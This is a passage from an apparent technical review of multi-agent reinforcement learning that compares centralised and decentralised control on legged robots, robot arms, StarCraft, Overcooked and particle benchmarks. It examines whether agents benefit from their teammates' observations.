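Their second example rules out such an agreement. The correct assignment for four agents changes every 25 steps, and only the coordinator can see it. If the coordinator sends a signal every 10 steps, the agents have the wrong assignment from step 25 to step 30, but they switch immediately at step 50 because a signal is sent at that step. If signals are more than 25 steps apart, the agents miss some changes. A team used to frequent signals also loses more if the coordinator breaks down.

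The example shows how often a coordinator should communicate when agents need one, but it assumes that they do, as does HearSee. Lee and colleagues agree that decentralised execution remains the right choice when agents interact weakly, communication is unreliable, or local observations reveal enough about the team's state.

The warehouse benchmark would be a fair test of their proposal, because robots can fail to see a requested shelf even when they share all their observations. The warehouse's operator would have the full list of requested shelves, and a coordinator could send each robot its next shelf every few steps.

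## One robot body under one controller or several

Warehouse robots need a radio network to share what they see, but the joint sensors of a single robot usually feed one onboard computer, so a designer can easily give every joint's controller all the readings. Limiting a leg's controller to that leg's readings is then a design choice rather than a hardware constraint.

This makes a legged robot a clean test of whether extra observations help. The test is also demanding, because the legs constantly affect each other. When one leg pushes off, the body tilts and the load on the other legs changes. A leg's own sensors detect part of this change, so its controller gets some information about the other legs even without their readings.

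Robot designers often borrow the idea of split control from insects, whose legs each seem to have their own local controller. They claim that a robot with split control learns faster, performs better once trained, and copes better with faults. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

### Faster learning

*Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller* (Schilling, Konen and colleagues, 2020) compares two controllers for a simulated six-legged robot trained to walk forward as fast as it could. The centralised controller was one network that received all 84 sensor readings and set all 18 joints. The decentralised controller had six networks, one for each leg. Each network received 42 numbers covering its own leg, the two neighbouring legs and the orientation of the body. Both controllers learned with PPO, and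 each had 15 training runs of 5,000 epochs (rounds of updates). On average, the decentralised controller reached the centralised controller's final performance after 2,187 epochs, less than half the training time.

The two designs differ in more than what each controller sees. Each leg's network also controls only three joints, and the six networks together have about four times as many weights as the single one. Any of these differences could have sped up learning.

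A later study pulled some of them apart. Schilling, Melnik and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized control and local information*, compared eight designs on a simulated four-legged robot with two joints per leg. Each leg supplies eight numbers, and another 11 describe the height, orientation and movement of the body. They trained every design ten times for 20 million steps, and later repeated the training with one reward that all controllers shared:

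| Design | Controllers | Inputs to each | Learning with one shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 1 | 43 | Slow |
| Two legs each (same side, or diagonal) | 2 | 27 | Fairly fast |
| One leg each, with both neighbouring legs in view | 4 | 35 | Slow, and slightly below the whole-body design at the end |
| One leg each, with one other leg in view (three versions) | 4 | 27 | Fairly fast in two versions, slow in the third |
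| One leg each, with only that leg in view | 4 | 19 | Fastest |

In the original training, every design eventually reached a return of about 3,000, but the whole-body design needed three to eight times as many steps to do so. The controllers that saw only their own leg reached an average return of 1,000 after 1.2 million steps, while even the best whole-body run needed 3.5 million. Several whole-body runs had returns near zero for a long time. The reward was forward speed minus penalties for effort and hard contacts, so a robot could avoid the penalties by standing still, and some controllers did this before they learned to walk.

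The decentralised designs had an advantage in this first round because each controller was penalised only for its own leg's effort. It could therefore learn which of its movements were wasteful, whereas the single controller received one total penalty for all eight joints. When all controllers received the same total reward, every decentralised design learned more slowly than before.

The shared-reward runs are the best evidence here about the effect of observations alone, because the designs with one controller per leg have the same outputs and reward and differ only in their inputs. Increasing the inputs from 19 to 35 cancelled the whole advantage over the centralised design. Other things matter besides the number of inputs. In the slow version with 27 inputs, the front legs' controllers observed the hind legs and the hind legs' controllers observed each other's legs, and this version did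 no better than the centralised design.

Extra weights don't explain the results either. Schilling and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and larger networks, matching the designs by total size. Large whole-body networks got almost no reward, while the performance of decentralised designs in which each leg received only its own penalties barely changed with size. They had also tuned the training settings on the whole-body design and reused them for the others, which favoured the centralised design. A larger whole-body network might still need its own settings.

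### Higher final performance

The decentralised design also ended up ahead on the six-legged robot. Schilling and colleagues tested each trained robot for 100 episodes. The decentralised robots averaged 657.11, with a standard deviation of 68.07 between training runs, and the centralised ones averaged 546.70, with a standard deviation of 131.23 (p = .011).

Much of this gap comes from centralised training runs that went badly. The best of the 30 robots was centralised and scored 770, against 764 for the best decentralised robot. But the five worst were also centralised, and two of them scored only 225 and 303. Without those two, the centralised average would be 590, and the gap would shrink by about two fifths. The decentralised design was still better in a typical run, with a median of 641 against 566. A designer who trained 15 robots of each design and kept only the best would have gained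 nothing from splitting the controller.

On flat ground, the centralised and decentralised four-legged robots showed no clear difference in final return, but the decentralised ones used less energy for the distance they covered. In *Hierarchical Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture for a Simulated Four-Legged Agent*, Zai El Amri, Hermes and Schilling (2022) found the same pattern when the robot had to walk to a random target. Both designs reached the target in at least 97% of attempts, but the decentralised robots used about a third less power.

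Other experiments favour one controller for the whole body. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Motor Skill Learning for Complex Robotic Systems*, trained a simulated quadruped, a humanoid, and a quadruped with an arm to walk over slopes and uneven ground. With MAPPO, in which each limb's controller saw and moved only its own limb, the robots earned less than with a single network. Guo and colleagues blame the loss of coordination between limbs. Their own method, DEMOS, lets training decide which limbs need each other:

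1. Each limb has its own network, which reads that limb's joints, the direction of gravity and a clock signal. The network proposes commands for every motor on the robot, and each motor follows the sum of the proposals.
2. Training adds a small penalty for proposals that move other limbs' motors, so a limb influences the rest of the body only if this earns enough reward.
3. After training, the method removes a limb's influence on a second limb if it is weaker than 4% of the second limb's influence on itself.

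DEMOS earned about as much reward as the single network, and removing the weak connections didn't reduce it. On the quadruped, no connection was weak enough to remove. On the humanoid, only the connections between the two legs remained, so each arm could work alone. On the quadruped with an arm, DEMOS could remove the arm's influence on the legs but had to keep the other connections.

These results suggest that the right communication scope depends on the body part, but the measure records only how large a limb's proposals are, not how much they vary. If one leg's network always added the same push to another leg, this would count as a strong connection even though it carried no information. The measure may therefore overstate how much the legs need from each other.

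The MAPPO result may be compatible with the success of the decentralised hexapod, because the two tests differed in terrain and in what each controller observed. The hexapod learned on flat ground, and its controllers observed neighbouring legs. Guo and colleagues trained on rough ground, and each limb's controller observed only its own limb. When Schilling and colleagues trained their four-legged robots on bumpy ground, the design whose controllers observed only their own leg also came last, with a return of 715, compared with 924 for the design that included both neighbouring legs. Both studies therefore suggest that a leg's controller needs information about other legs when the ground is uneven.

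*A unified CPG-based and multi-agent control framework for low-cost quadruped robots* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested both kinds of controller on a small physical robot. Each controller had 20 trials on each of obstacles, ramps, stairs and uneven ground. Separate leg controllers completed 63 of their 80 trials, almost the same as the 65 completed by a single whole-body network. The leg controllers used slightly more energy on all four kinds of ground, the opposite of the simulated result. This energy evidence is weak, because the robot can't measure torque and Wu and colleagues estimated energy from how far the motors lagged behind their commands.

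The most reliable controller in that experiment combined leg controllers with a built-in generator of walking rhythms, which coordinates the legs centrally by giving them a shared rhythm. It completed 75 trials, compared with 63 for the generator alone. Wu and colleagues didn't combine the generator with a whole-body network, so the experiment can't show whether splitting the controller contributed to the gain.

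### Central plans and local legs

Walking is only part of what a robot has to do. Zai El Amri and colleagues compared flat designs, in which each controller sets joints directly, with designs that have two levels. In a two-level design, a high-level controller reads facts about the whole robot, such as its position and the direction of the target. Every few steps it sends a short list of numbers to the low-level controllers that move the joints. The low-level controllers learned to walk in the first task and stayed fixed afterwards. These are the percentages of successful attempts on flat ground, averaged over ten training runs:

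| Design | Walk to a target, steady reward | Walk to a target, reward only on arrival | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, one controller | 97.1 | 0.5 | 17.0 |
| Flat, one per leg | 99.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Two levels, one controller at each | 89.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 |
| Two levels, one high-level controller and one per leg below | 94.3 | 99.6 | 50.0 |
| Two levels, one per leg at both | 98.5 | 82.1 | 25.7 |

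The flat designs started the second task from scratch, so their failure there mostly shows the value of having already learned to walk. The flat designs in the table's maze results had already trained on the first task, and there the single controller beat the four separate ones.

The comparisons among the two-level designs are fairer. Splitting the low level raised success from 44.9% to 99.6% in the second task and from 18.6% to 50.0% in the maze. Splitting the high level as well lowered success in both tasks. This makes sense because turning left or right in a maze is one decision for the whole body, and four high-level controllers have to make the same choice. The best design, with one high-level controller and a split low level, resembles the coordinator that Lee and colleagues propose for warehouses, which sends agents a signal every few steps and leaves the details to them.

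### How many joints away an agent can see

Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides one simulated robot among several agents, and it looks well suited to testing how much of the body each agent needs to observe. One parameter sets how far from its own joints each agent can observe, so an experimenter could train the same robot with the same algorithm at every setting, from an agent's own joints alone to the whole body.

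Experimenters tend to choose one depth for each robot. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) makes every joint an agent and uses a depth of 1. *MA2QL* (2022) varies the depth by robot, from 0 for Swimmer and Ant to 16 for a Humanoid with 17 agents, which lets each agent observe the whole body. We can't learn the effect of depth by comparing scores from these papers, because the robots, algorithms and actions also differ. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* restricts each joint to 31 possible commands, while the original benchmark allows any value in a range.

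These papers also describe the parameter differently. It is a distance along the body in *Mingling Foresight with Imagination*, the number of neighbouring joints an agent observes in *AgentMixer* (2024), and the number of nearest agents in *MA2QL*. The difference matters for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that *MA2QL* divides into two agents of three joints each. If a depth of 1 means one agent away, each agent sees the entire robot, and *MA2QL* lists the task as fully observed. If it means one joint away, each agent sees only the nearest joint of the other leg.

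The experiment on a four-legged robot with 19, 27, 35 or 43 inputs is therefore better evidence of how depth affects learning than the benchmark designed to vary depth. Its shared-reward runs suggest that a shallow view speeds up learning on flat ground.

### Rough ground

Uneven ground is a mild test of how well a controller copes with surprises. Schilling and colleagues trained and tested their six-legged robots on flat ground and on ground with bumps up to 10 cm high:

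| Trained on | Tested on | One controller per leg | One controller | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | 657 | 547 | .011 |
| Flat | Uneven | 398 | 334 | .102 |
| Uneven | Uneven | 424 | 382 | .023 |
| Uneven | Flat | 493 | 442 | .050 |

The decentralised robots scored higher in every row, but they weren't more robust. Both designs lost 39% of their reward when they moved from the flat ground they had trained on to uneven ground. The decentralised robots still scored higher there because they had walked better on flat ground. With 15 cm bumps, the decentralised robots lost 46% and the centralised ones lost 50%, a small difference given how much the runs vary. Schilling and colleagues had expected decentralisation to help robots adapt, but they report that they couldn't show it.

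On the four-legged robot, how much of the body each controller observed mattered more than the number of controllers. Schilling and colleagues trained the controllers on flat ground and tested them on increasingly bumpy terrain. Controllers that observed both neighbouring legs did best. Those that observed only their own leg had learned fastest under the shared reward, but they couldn't earn a positive average return on the bumpiest ground. The whole-body controllers varied widely in performance, and some adapted very badly.

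The neighbours' readings were almost irrelevant on flat ground but mattered on bumpy ground. A designer who picks the observation scope that gives the fastest learning on flat ground would therefore choose the one that fails first outdoors.

### Broken and misplaced parts

The strongest case for local observations comes from experiments with faults. Zhao and colleagues used a robot arm mounted on a wheeled base, which had to bring the end of the arm to a target point. They trained three versions in simulation and ran them on the real robot without further training: a single controller with all observations, separate base and arm controllers that each received all observations, and separate controllers that each received only local observations.

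When the whole robot worked, all three versions reached the targets. The single controller came closest, and the locally observing pair was nearly as good. Zhao and colleagues then disabled the arm, so that only the base could bring it to the target. The locally observing pair got closest. The single controller remained fairly stable, but the pair with full observations drove away from the target in all three trials. They then disabled the arm in a position it had never started from in training. Only the locally observing pair still reached the targets consistently, while the single controller failed in some trials.

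Repeating the tests in a second simulator, with ten slightly different targets around each of the three original ones, gave the same ranking. This shows how reliably each trained controller works, but not how a different training run would have turned out.

Limiting the view made the robot more robust, but splitting the controller alone did not. With a full view, the robot did worse with two controllers than with one. A likely reason is that a frozen arm produces readings that never occurred in training. If the base's network takes those readings as input, its output can change unpredictably. Without them, the base keeps working as usual.

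This failure can occur even though single and separate controllers have equivalent policy gradients, because that equivalence doesn't determine how the trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that two networks with a full view would need more training data to become equally robust.

Guo and colleagues tested smaller faults by adding noise to one motor's readings or locking the motor, in either the quadruped's left front leg or the humanoid's left arm. With DEMOS, a faulty arm had almost no effect on the humanoid's walking, because training had disconnected the arms from the legs. The single network's reward dropped quickly with the same fault. The faults also harmed the quadruped less with DEMOS, even though its legs had stayed connected, presumably because the penalty had weakened their influence on each other.

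Isolation doesn't help when the broken part is essential. The humanoid couldn't cope with a large fault in one of its legs, and Guo and colleagues point out that people can't walk normally on a broken leg either. The robot with a base and an arm can handle a disabled arm more easily than a disabled base, because the base can still move the arm towards the target. If the base is disabled, no choice of observations would bring a distant target within the arm's reach.

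In both experiments, the robots also first encountered the fault after training. Robot designers often vary friction, weight and other conditions during training so that the controller can handle surprises, and they could lock random motors in the same way. A whole-body controller trained with locked motors would be a stronger baseline. It might do better than one with only local observations, because it could detect the fault and change how it uses the healthy joints.

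Designers can also reuse separate controllers. Guo and colleagues successfully replaced the humanoid's arm controllers with new ones for carrying a box, holding a stick or holding a cup, without retraining the legs. The single network couldn't transfer in this way, and the limbs trained with MAPPO lost performance.

### What Zhao and colleagues' robustness bound covers

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for local views, based on Qu and colleagues' exponential decay result for agents on a fixed graph. If two starting situations differ only beyond κ hops from agent i, as after a knock to a distant joint, agent i's expected discounted reward differs by at most r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest local reward. Because the team's reward is the average of the agents' rewards, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the team's return also changes by at most this amount. Their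 theorem includes an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the proof doesn't need and which only loosens the bound.

The added step has a gap. It applies the bound to every agent, but the two situations are identical only near agent i. The agent that receives the knock is zero hops from the change, so its rewards can differ immediately. To repair the argument, let dⱼ be the number of hops from agent j to the knocked agent. Influence travels one hop per step, so agent j's rewards can differ only from step dⱼ on, and the team's return changes by at most

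(r̄ / (1 − γ)) · (1/n) Σⱼ γ^(dⱼ),

where n is the number of agents. Suppose ten agents stand in a line, γ is 0.9, and the knock hits the agent at one end. The bound is then 65% of the largest possible return. If every agent could see the whole team, all of them could react to the knock one step later, and the same reasoning would give 91%. Local views do limit how fast a disturbance can spread, but the guarantee is much weaker than an exponentially small loss.

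The bound is of little use for the robot in the experiment. The base and arm are direct neighbours, so with γ = 0.99 the repaired bound is 99.5% of the largest possible return, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem also covers only a change in the starting state and action, after which the robot works normally. It therefore applies to an arm that starts in an unusual position, but not to a disabled arm, which changes how the robot responds at every step.

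## Tests of which benchmarks need information from teammates

Sharing observations can raise a team's best attainable return only if one agent observes something that is relevant to a teammate's present or future choice, and that the teammate doesn't already know and can't infer from its own observations. *SMACv2* calls this condition "meaningful partial observability". On tasks that don't meet it, we should expect centralised and decentralised execution to perform equally well. Few benchmark designers checked for this condition, and researchers who later did found that many popular tasks don't meet it.

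### StarCraft battles that a fixed script can win

If a battle always starts the same way and every action has a predictable outcome, agents don't need to observe anything. The best plan is a script that lists what each agent does at each step. A policy like this is called open-loop because nothing that happens during the battle affects it.

In the original SMAC, each map always has the same units in the same starting positions. *SMACv2* therefore trained open-loop MAPPO and QMIX agents, which received only their agent number and the step count. The critic and the mixer still used the full state during training. With MAPPO, the open-loop agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they did much worse but still won often. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good open-loop policy on all but four maps: 5m_vs_6m,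 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

The open-loop MAPPO agents could still tell which enemies were close. They kept SMAC's list of the actions each agent can take, and an attack is on that list only if its target is within shooting range. Without the list, they might have won less often.

In a second test, the experimenters hid every feature of the observations and the state, and trained a new network to predict the team values of a trained QMIX team. The error was only 5–10% of the average value for most of the episode. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the value of a team that usually wins changes predictably over time. A network can predict that value well and still rank two similar actions incorrectly.

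Even on the maps where agents need their own observations, they seldom need their teammates'. Units can see farther than they can shoot and the two armies start close together, so an agent can walk up to an enemy it sees and attack.

### Hiding an enemy from most of the team

The new benchmark draws each team's unit types at random, randomises the starting positions, and gives units their true sight and attack ranges from the game. In some battles the enemies start as a mirror image of the team, and in others they surround it. Open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any of the new maps.

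Random starts force agents to look around, but they don't force agents to rely on each other. For that, the experimenters added a harder setting, the extended partial observability challenge:

1. The first agent to spot an enemy can see that enemy as usual.
2. Each teammate then gets one random draw, which succeeds with probability p.
3. A teammate whose draw fails can't see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range.
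4. Agents no longer receive the list of available actions, and an impossible attack does nothing.

Six agents fight five enemies, and the recommended setting is p = 0, so only the first agent to spot an enemy ever sees it. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps with p = 1 but struggled to win even a modest share of battles with p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0. When agents kept the list of available actions, p made little difference. The experimenters think the list encourages agents to attack whenever they can. It also shows a teammate that a hidden enemy is in range, which partly undoes the hiding.

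The challenge tests whether agents can pass on what they know through their behaviour, for example by moving towards an enemy that their teammates can't see. It doesn't test centralised execution, because changing p changes what each agent sees individually. A direct test would keep p = 0 and let the agents share their observations. Sharing should recover much of the loss but not all of it, because the whole team loses sight of an enemy if the only agent that can see it dies.

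### Agents that observe nothing

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) removed even the step count, so their agents learned from the reward alone.

They first used a small task called the Prediction Game. At each step, each of four agents picks an action and predicts what the other three will pick, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Normally, an agent observes the previous actions of its two neighbours. After training the agents together with IPPO, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with partners that follow a fixed cycle. Each of these partners repeats one action for a few steps and then moves on to the next, starting from a random point in the cycle. These are the average scores over ten seeds:

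| | Observations, memory | Observations, no memory | Blind, memory | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced by fixed partners | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the agents with observations because they could agree on a pattern everyone could predict, such as always picking the same action. The agents with observations had mostly learned to do this too, so they did no better than the blind agents when their partners changed.

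The size of the drop fits this explanation. With four possible actions, a learner that can still predict the other learner's action but has to guess those of the two fixed partners is right (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = 50% of the time. The teams kept between 42% and 51% of their scores.

Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from scratch alongside the fixed partners. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks were also capable of using observations in the first version of the game, but doing so had little benefit there.

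Agents can score lower with new partners for reasons other than ignoring their observations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together in a small kitchen and both see everything. In the hardest layout, pairs that had trained together scored 163, but cooks from separate training runs scored only 59 together. The second score rose to 140 when training episodes started from a wide range of situations. The cooks from separate runs had mostly failed because an unfamiliar partner led them into situations they had never met in training.

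Blind agents, which can't sense even their own joint angles, also earned what Tessera and colleagues call non-trivial returns in several tasks of MaBrax, a fast version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Such tasks usually reward a robot at every step for not falling over, so a blind robot can earn some reward without walking well. The result shows that part of the return in MaBrax needs no observations, whether the agent's own or its teammates', though it doesn't show that blind robots match robots with sensors.

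### Measuring what a teammate's history adds

Blind agents are a crude test, because an agent that does badly without any observations may still need nothing from its teammates. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the dependence between teammates directly. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, on 37 scenarios with ten seeds.

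Most of their measures use mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Here H(X) is the entropy of X, or how uncertain we are about it, so I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know Y. The conditional version, I(X; Y | Z), is how much Y adds when we already know Z. Let Oⱼ be agent j's current observation, Aⱼ its action, Hⱼ its memory and τⱼ its history of observations and actions up to the previous step. The measures are:

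- **Memory gap**: the return of agents with memory minus the return of agents without it.
- **Observation–action relevance**: I(Oⱼ; Aⱼ), how well the current observation predicts the action.
- **History–action relevance**: I(Hⱼ; Aⱼ | Oⱼ), how much memory adds to that prediction.
- **Private information flow** from i to j: I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), how much agent i's history and observation help predict agent j's action when we already know agent j's own.
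- **Action–action coupling**: I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), how closely two agents' simultaneous actions are linked, beyond what their observations explain.
- **Directed action information**: I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), averaged over the episode, or how much agent i's past helps predict what agent j does next.

Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the total uncertainty it could remove, which gives a number between 0 and 1. For private information flow, the divisor is H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), the uncertainty about agent j's action that remains once τⱼ and Oⱼ are known. A value of 0.1 would mean that the teammate's information removes a tenth of that uncertainty.

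Estimates of mutual information are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated data. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recomputed the measures, and counted a measure as present if its real value exceeded the shuffled average. A scenario passes if any agent passes with any of the four training set-ups. For memory, they also required a statistically significant gap in return.

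| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises return | Private information flow | Linked simultaneous actions | Past predicts teammate's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
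| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory was needed for a high return in only 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). All the trained policies depended on history to some degree, but in most scenarios this didn't increase their return.

That 43% is probably an underestimate. Although memory can't lower the best attainable return, agents without it scored higher in nine of the eleven OvercookedV2 kitchens and about 1,000 points higher in MaBrax's Ant task. The networks with memory trained badly in those scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory would have helped if they had trained well.

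### Simple Reference, Speaker-Listener and Simple Spread

A closer study of three particle tasks used MAPPO with memory. In Simple Reference, two agents both move, and each sees the other's goal but not its own, so they have to tell each other where to go. They can send rich messages at every step. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker signals the goal through a much narrower channel. In Simple Spread, the agents can't send messages.

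| Task | Gain in return from memory | History–action relevance | Private information flow | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | 6.5 | About 0.06 | Low | Low |
| Speaker-Listener | 14.8 | About 0.10 | Lower than in Simple Spread | Above 0.15 |
| Simple Spread | 2.5 | Highest | Highest | About 0.12 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that how agents receive information affects how they coordinate. When messages repeat the goal at every step, agents mostly react to what they currently observe. The speaker's past strongly predicts what the listener does because the listener has no other source for the goal.

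Private information flow is harder to interpret, because a low value can mean that the agents already get what they need through a channel in the task. In Simple Reference, neither agent can find its goal without the other, but the value is low because each agent's observation includes its teammate's message. Once the message has arrived, the rest of the teammate's history adds little.

Information flow between agents is highest in Simple Spread, although agents there already see where everyone is and Santos and colleagues found that sharing observations gave no benefit. Tessera and colleagues suggest that agents condition on each other's private histories to avoid heading for the same landmark, but a decentralised agent can't condition on a history it doesn't receive.

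### Why the exact value is always zero

In fact, private information flow should be zero for any decentralised team. Agent j draws its action from πⱼ(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ). Once we know τⱼ and Oⱼ, only the agent's own random draw remains uncertain, and no teammate's history can predict that. Therefore

P(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ, τᵢ, Oᵢ) = P(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ),

and the conditional mutual information is exactly zero, whatever the task.

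The positive estimates in 26 scenarios must come from the estimation method or from inputs that the measure leaves out, such as a list of available actions. The method compares moments when agent j's history was similar, because it almost never finds two identical histories. Agent i's view can then help to distinguish moments that look alike in the data but that agent j could tell apart. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history.

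The estimates can still show where teammates' views differ. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so a teammate's history is redundant even for a crude estimator, and only one of five layouts passed. OvercookedV2 limits how far cooks can see and hides facts such as the current recipe from some of them, and nine of eleven layouts passed. The measure therefore tracks what the designers changed, and Tessera and colleagues treat the rise from 20% to 82% as validation. But different views are only one requirement for sharing to help, and the measure can't show whether the hidden information would change anyone's best action.

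The threshold is also lenient. If the real and shuffled values differed only by noise, a real value would exceed the shuffled average about half the time, and each scenario has several chances to pass.

Failing a test doesn't prove that the information is useless, either. These measures describe the policies that training found, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, and a stronger algorithm might produce different results. The clearest example is Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, so each always lacks useful information that the other has. Yet Hanabi didn't pass the test for private information flow. The players either got the information through hints, which count as part of their own history, or never learned to use it.

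### Giving agents the missing information

The most direct test is to train agents with their teammates' observations and see whether they get higher rewards. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) did this on three benchmarks: SMACv2, a football counterattack in which players have a limited sensing radius, and CAGE Challenge 4, in which six agents attack a simulated computer network. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who tested the robot arm.)

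| Task | IPPO, own view | IPPO, all views | MAPPO, own view | MAPPO, all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units | 14.5 | 17.1 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| SMACv2, 5 Terran units | 14.4 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| SMACv2, 5 Zerg units | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Football counterattack | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| CAGE Challenge 4 | 1,436 | 1,763 | 990 | 2,110 |

Sharing helped in every case, and by 18–25% on SMACv2. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller gains are less certain than their consistency suggests.

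On SMACv2, agents got most of the gain from full sharing with far less data. With the HiComm method, an agent asks one teammate for information about one unit at each step. This used 3–5% of the data that full sharing needs and recovered 62–73% of the gain.

In the network attack, the apparent need for information depends partly on the algorithm. With MAPPO, sharing information seems to add 1,120 points. But IPPO agents scored 446 points more than MAPPO agents with the same local views, so at least 446 of the 1,120 points made up for poor training rather than missing information.

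*HiComm*'s result on SMACv2 conflicts with an earlier one. *AgentMixer* compared ordinary MAPPO with a version whose agents used the full state when acting, found similar performance, and concluded that global information isn't important for learning on SMACv2. The results may differ because *HiComm* gave each agent its own and its teammates' views rather than the full state. The full state didn't help QMIX agents on MMM2 either. One paper also measured reward and the other win rates. *AgentMixer*'s result doesn't rule out that teammates hold useful information on SMACv2.

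### What a tie means

On some tasks, such as StarCraft maps that agents can win with a script, teammates have no useful information to share. If centralised and decentralised execution perform equally well on such a task, this shows only that the extra inputs did not prevent the agents from learning equally well. If centralised execution does worse, the extra inputs or the joint choice of actions made learning harder. Neither result predicts how the two would compare on a task with hidden information.

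When centralised and decentralised teams perform equally well on a task where teammates hold information an agent needs, there are two main explanations. The centralised team may have failed to use the information, because the network was unsuitable or training was too short. Or the decentralised team may have found another way to get it, as QMIX agents did in Speaker-Listener when the speaker learned to signal the goal. An experimenter can find out which by blocking the signals. If the decentralised team's return then falls sharply, the information mattered and the agents had been passing it on.

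Policies with almost the same return can also coordinate very differently, as Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found in *Coordination Matters*. In their task, agents choose jobs at different places, and when several choose the same job, only the closest agent keeps it. Penalising agents for choosing the same job changed their behaviour but barely changed the return from the task itself.

The same count would help in comparisons of centralised and decentralised execution. If agents that share observations choose the same job less often but get no more reward, they are using their teammates' information on a task where it has little value. If they choose the same job just as often, they probably haven't learned to use the information.
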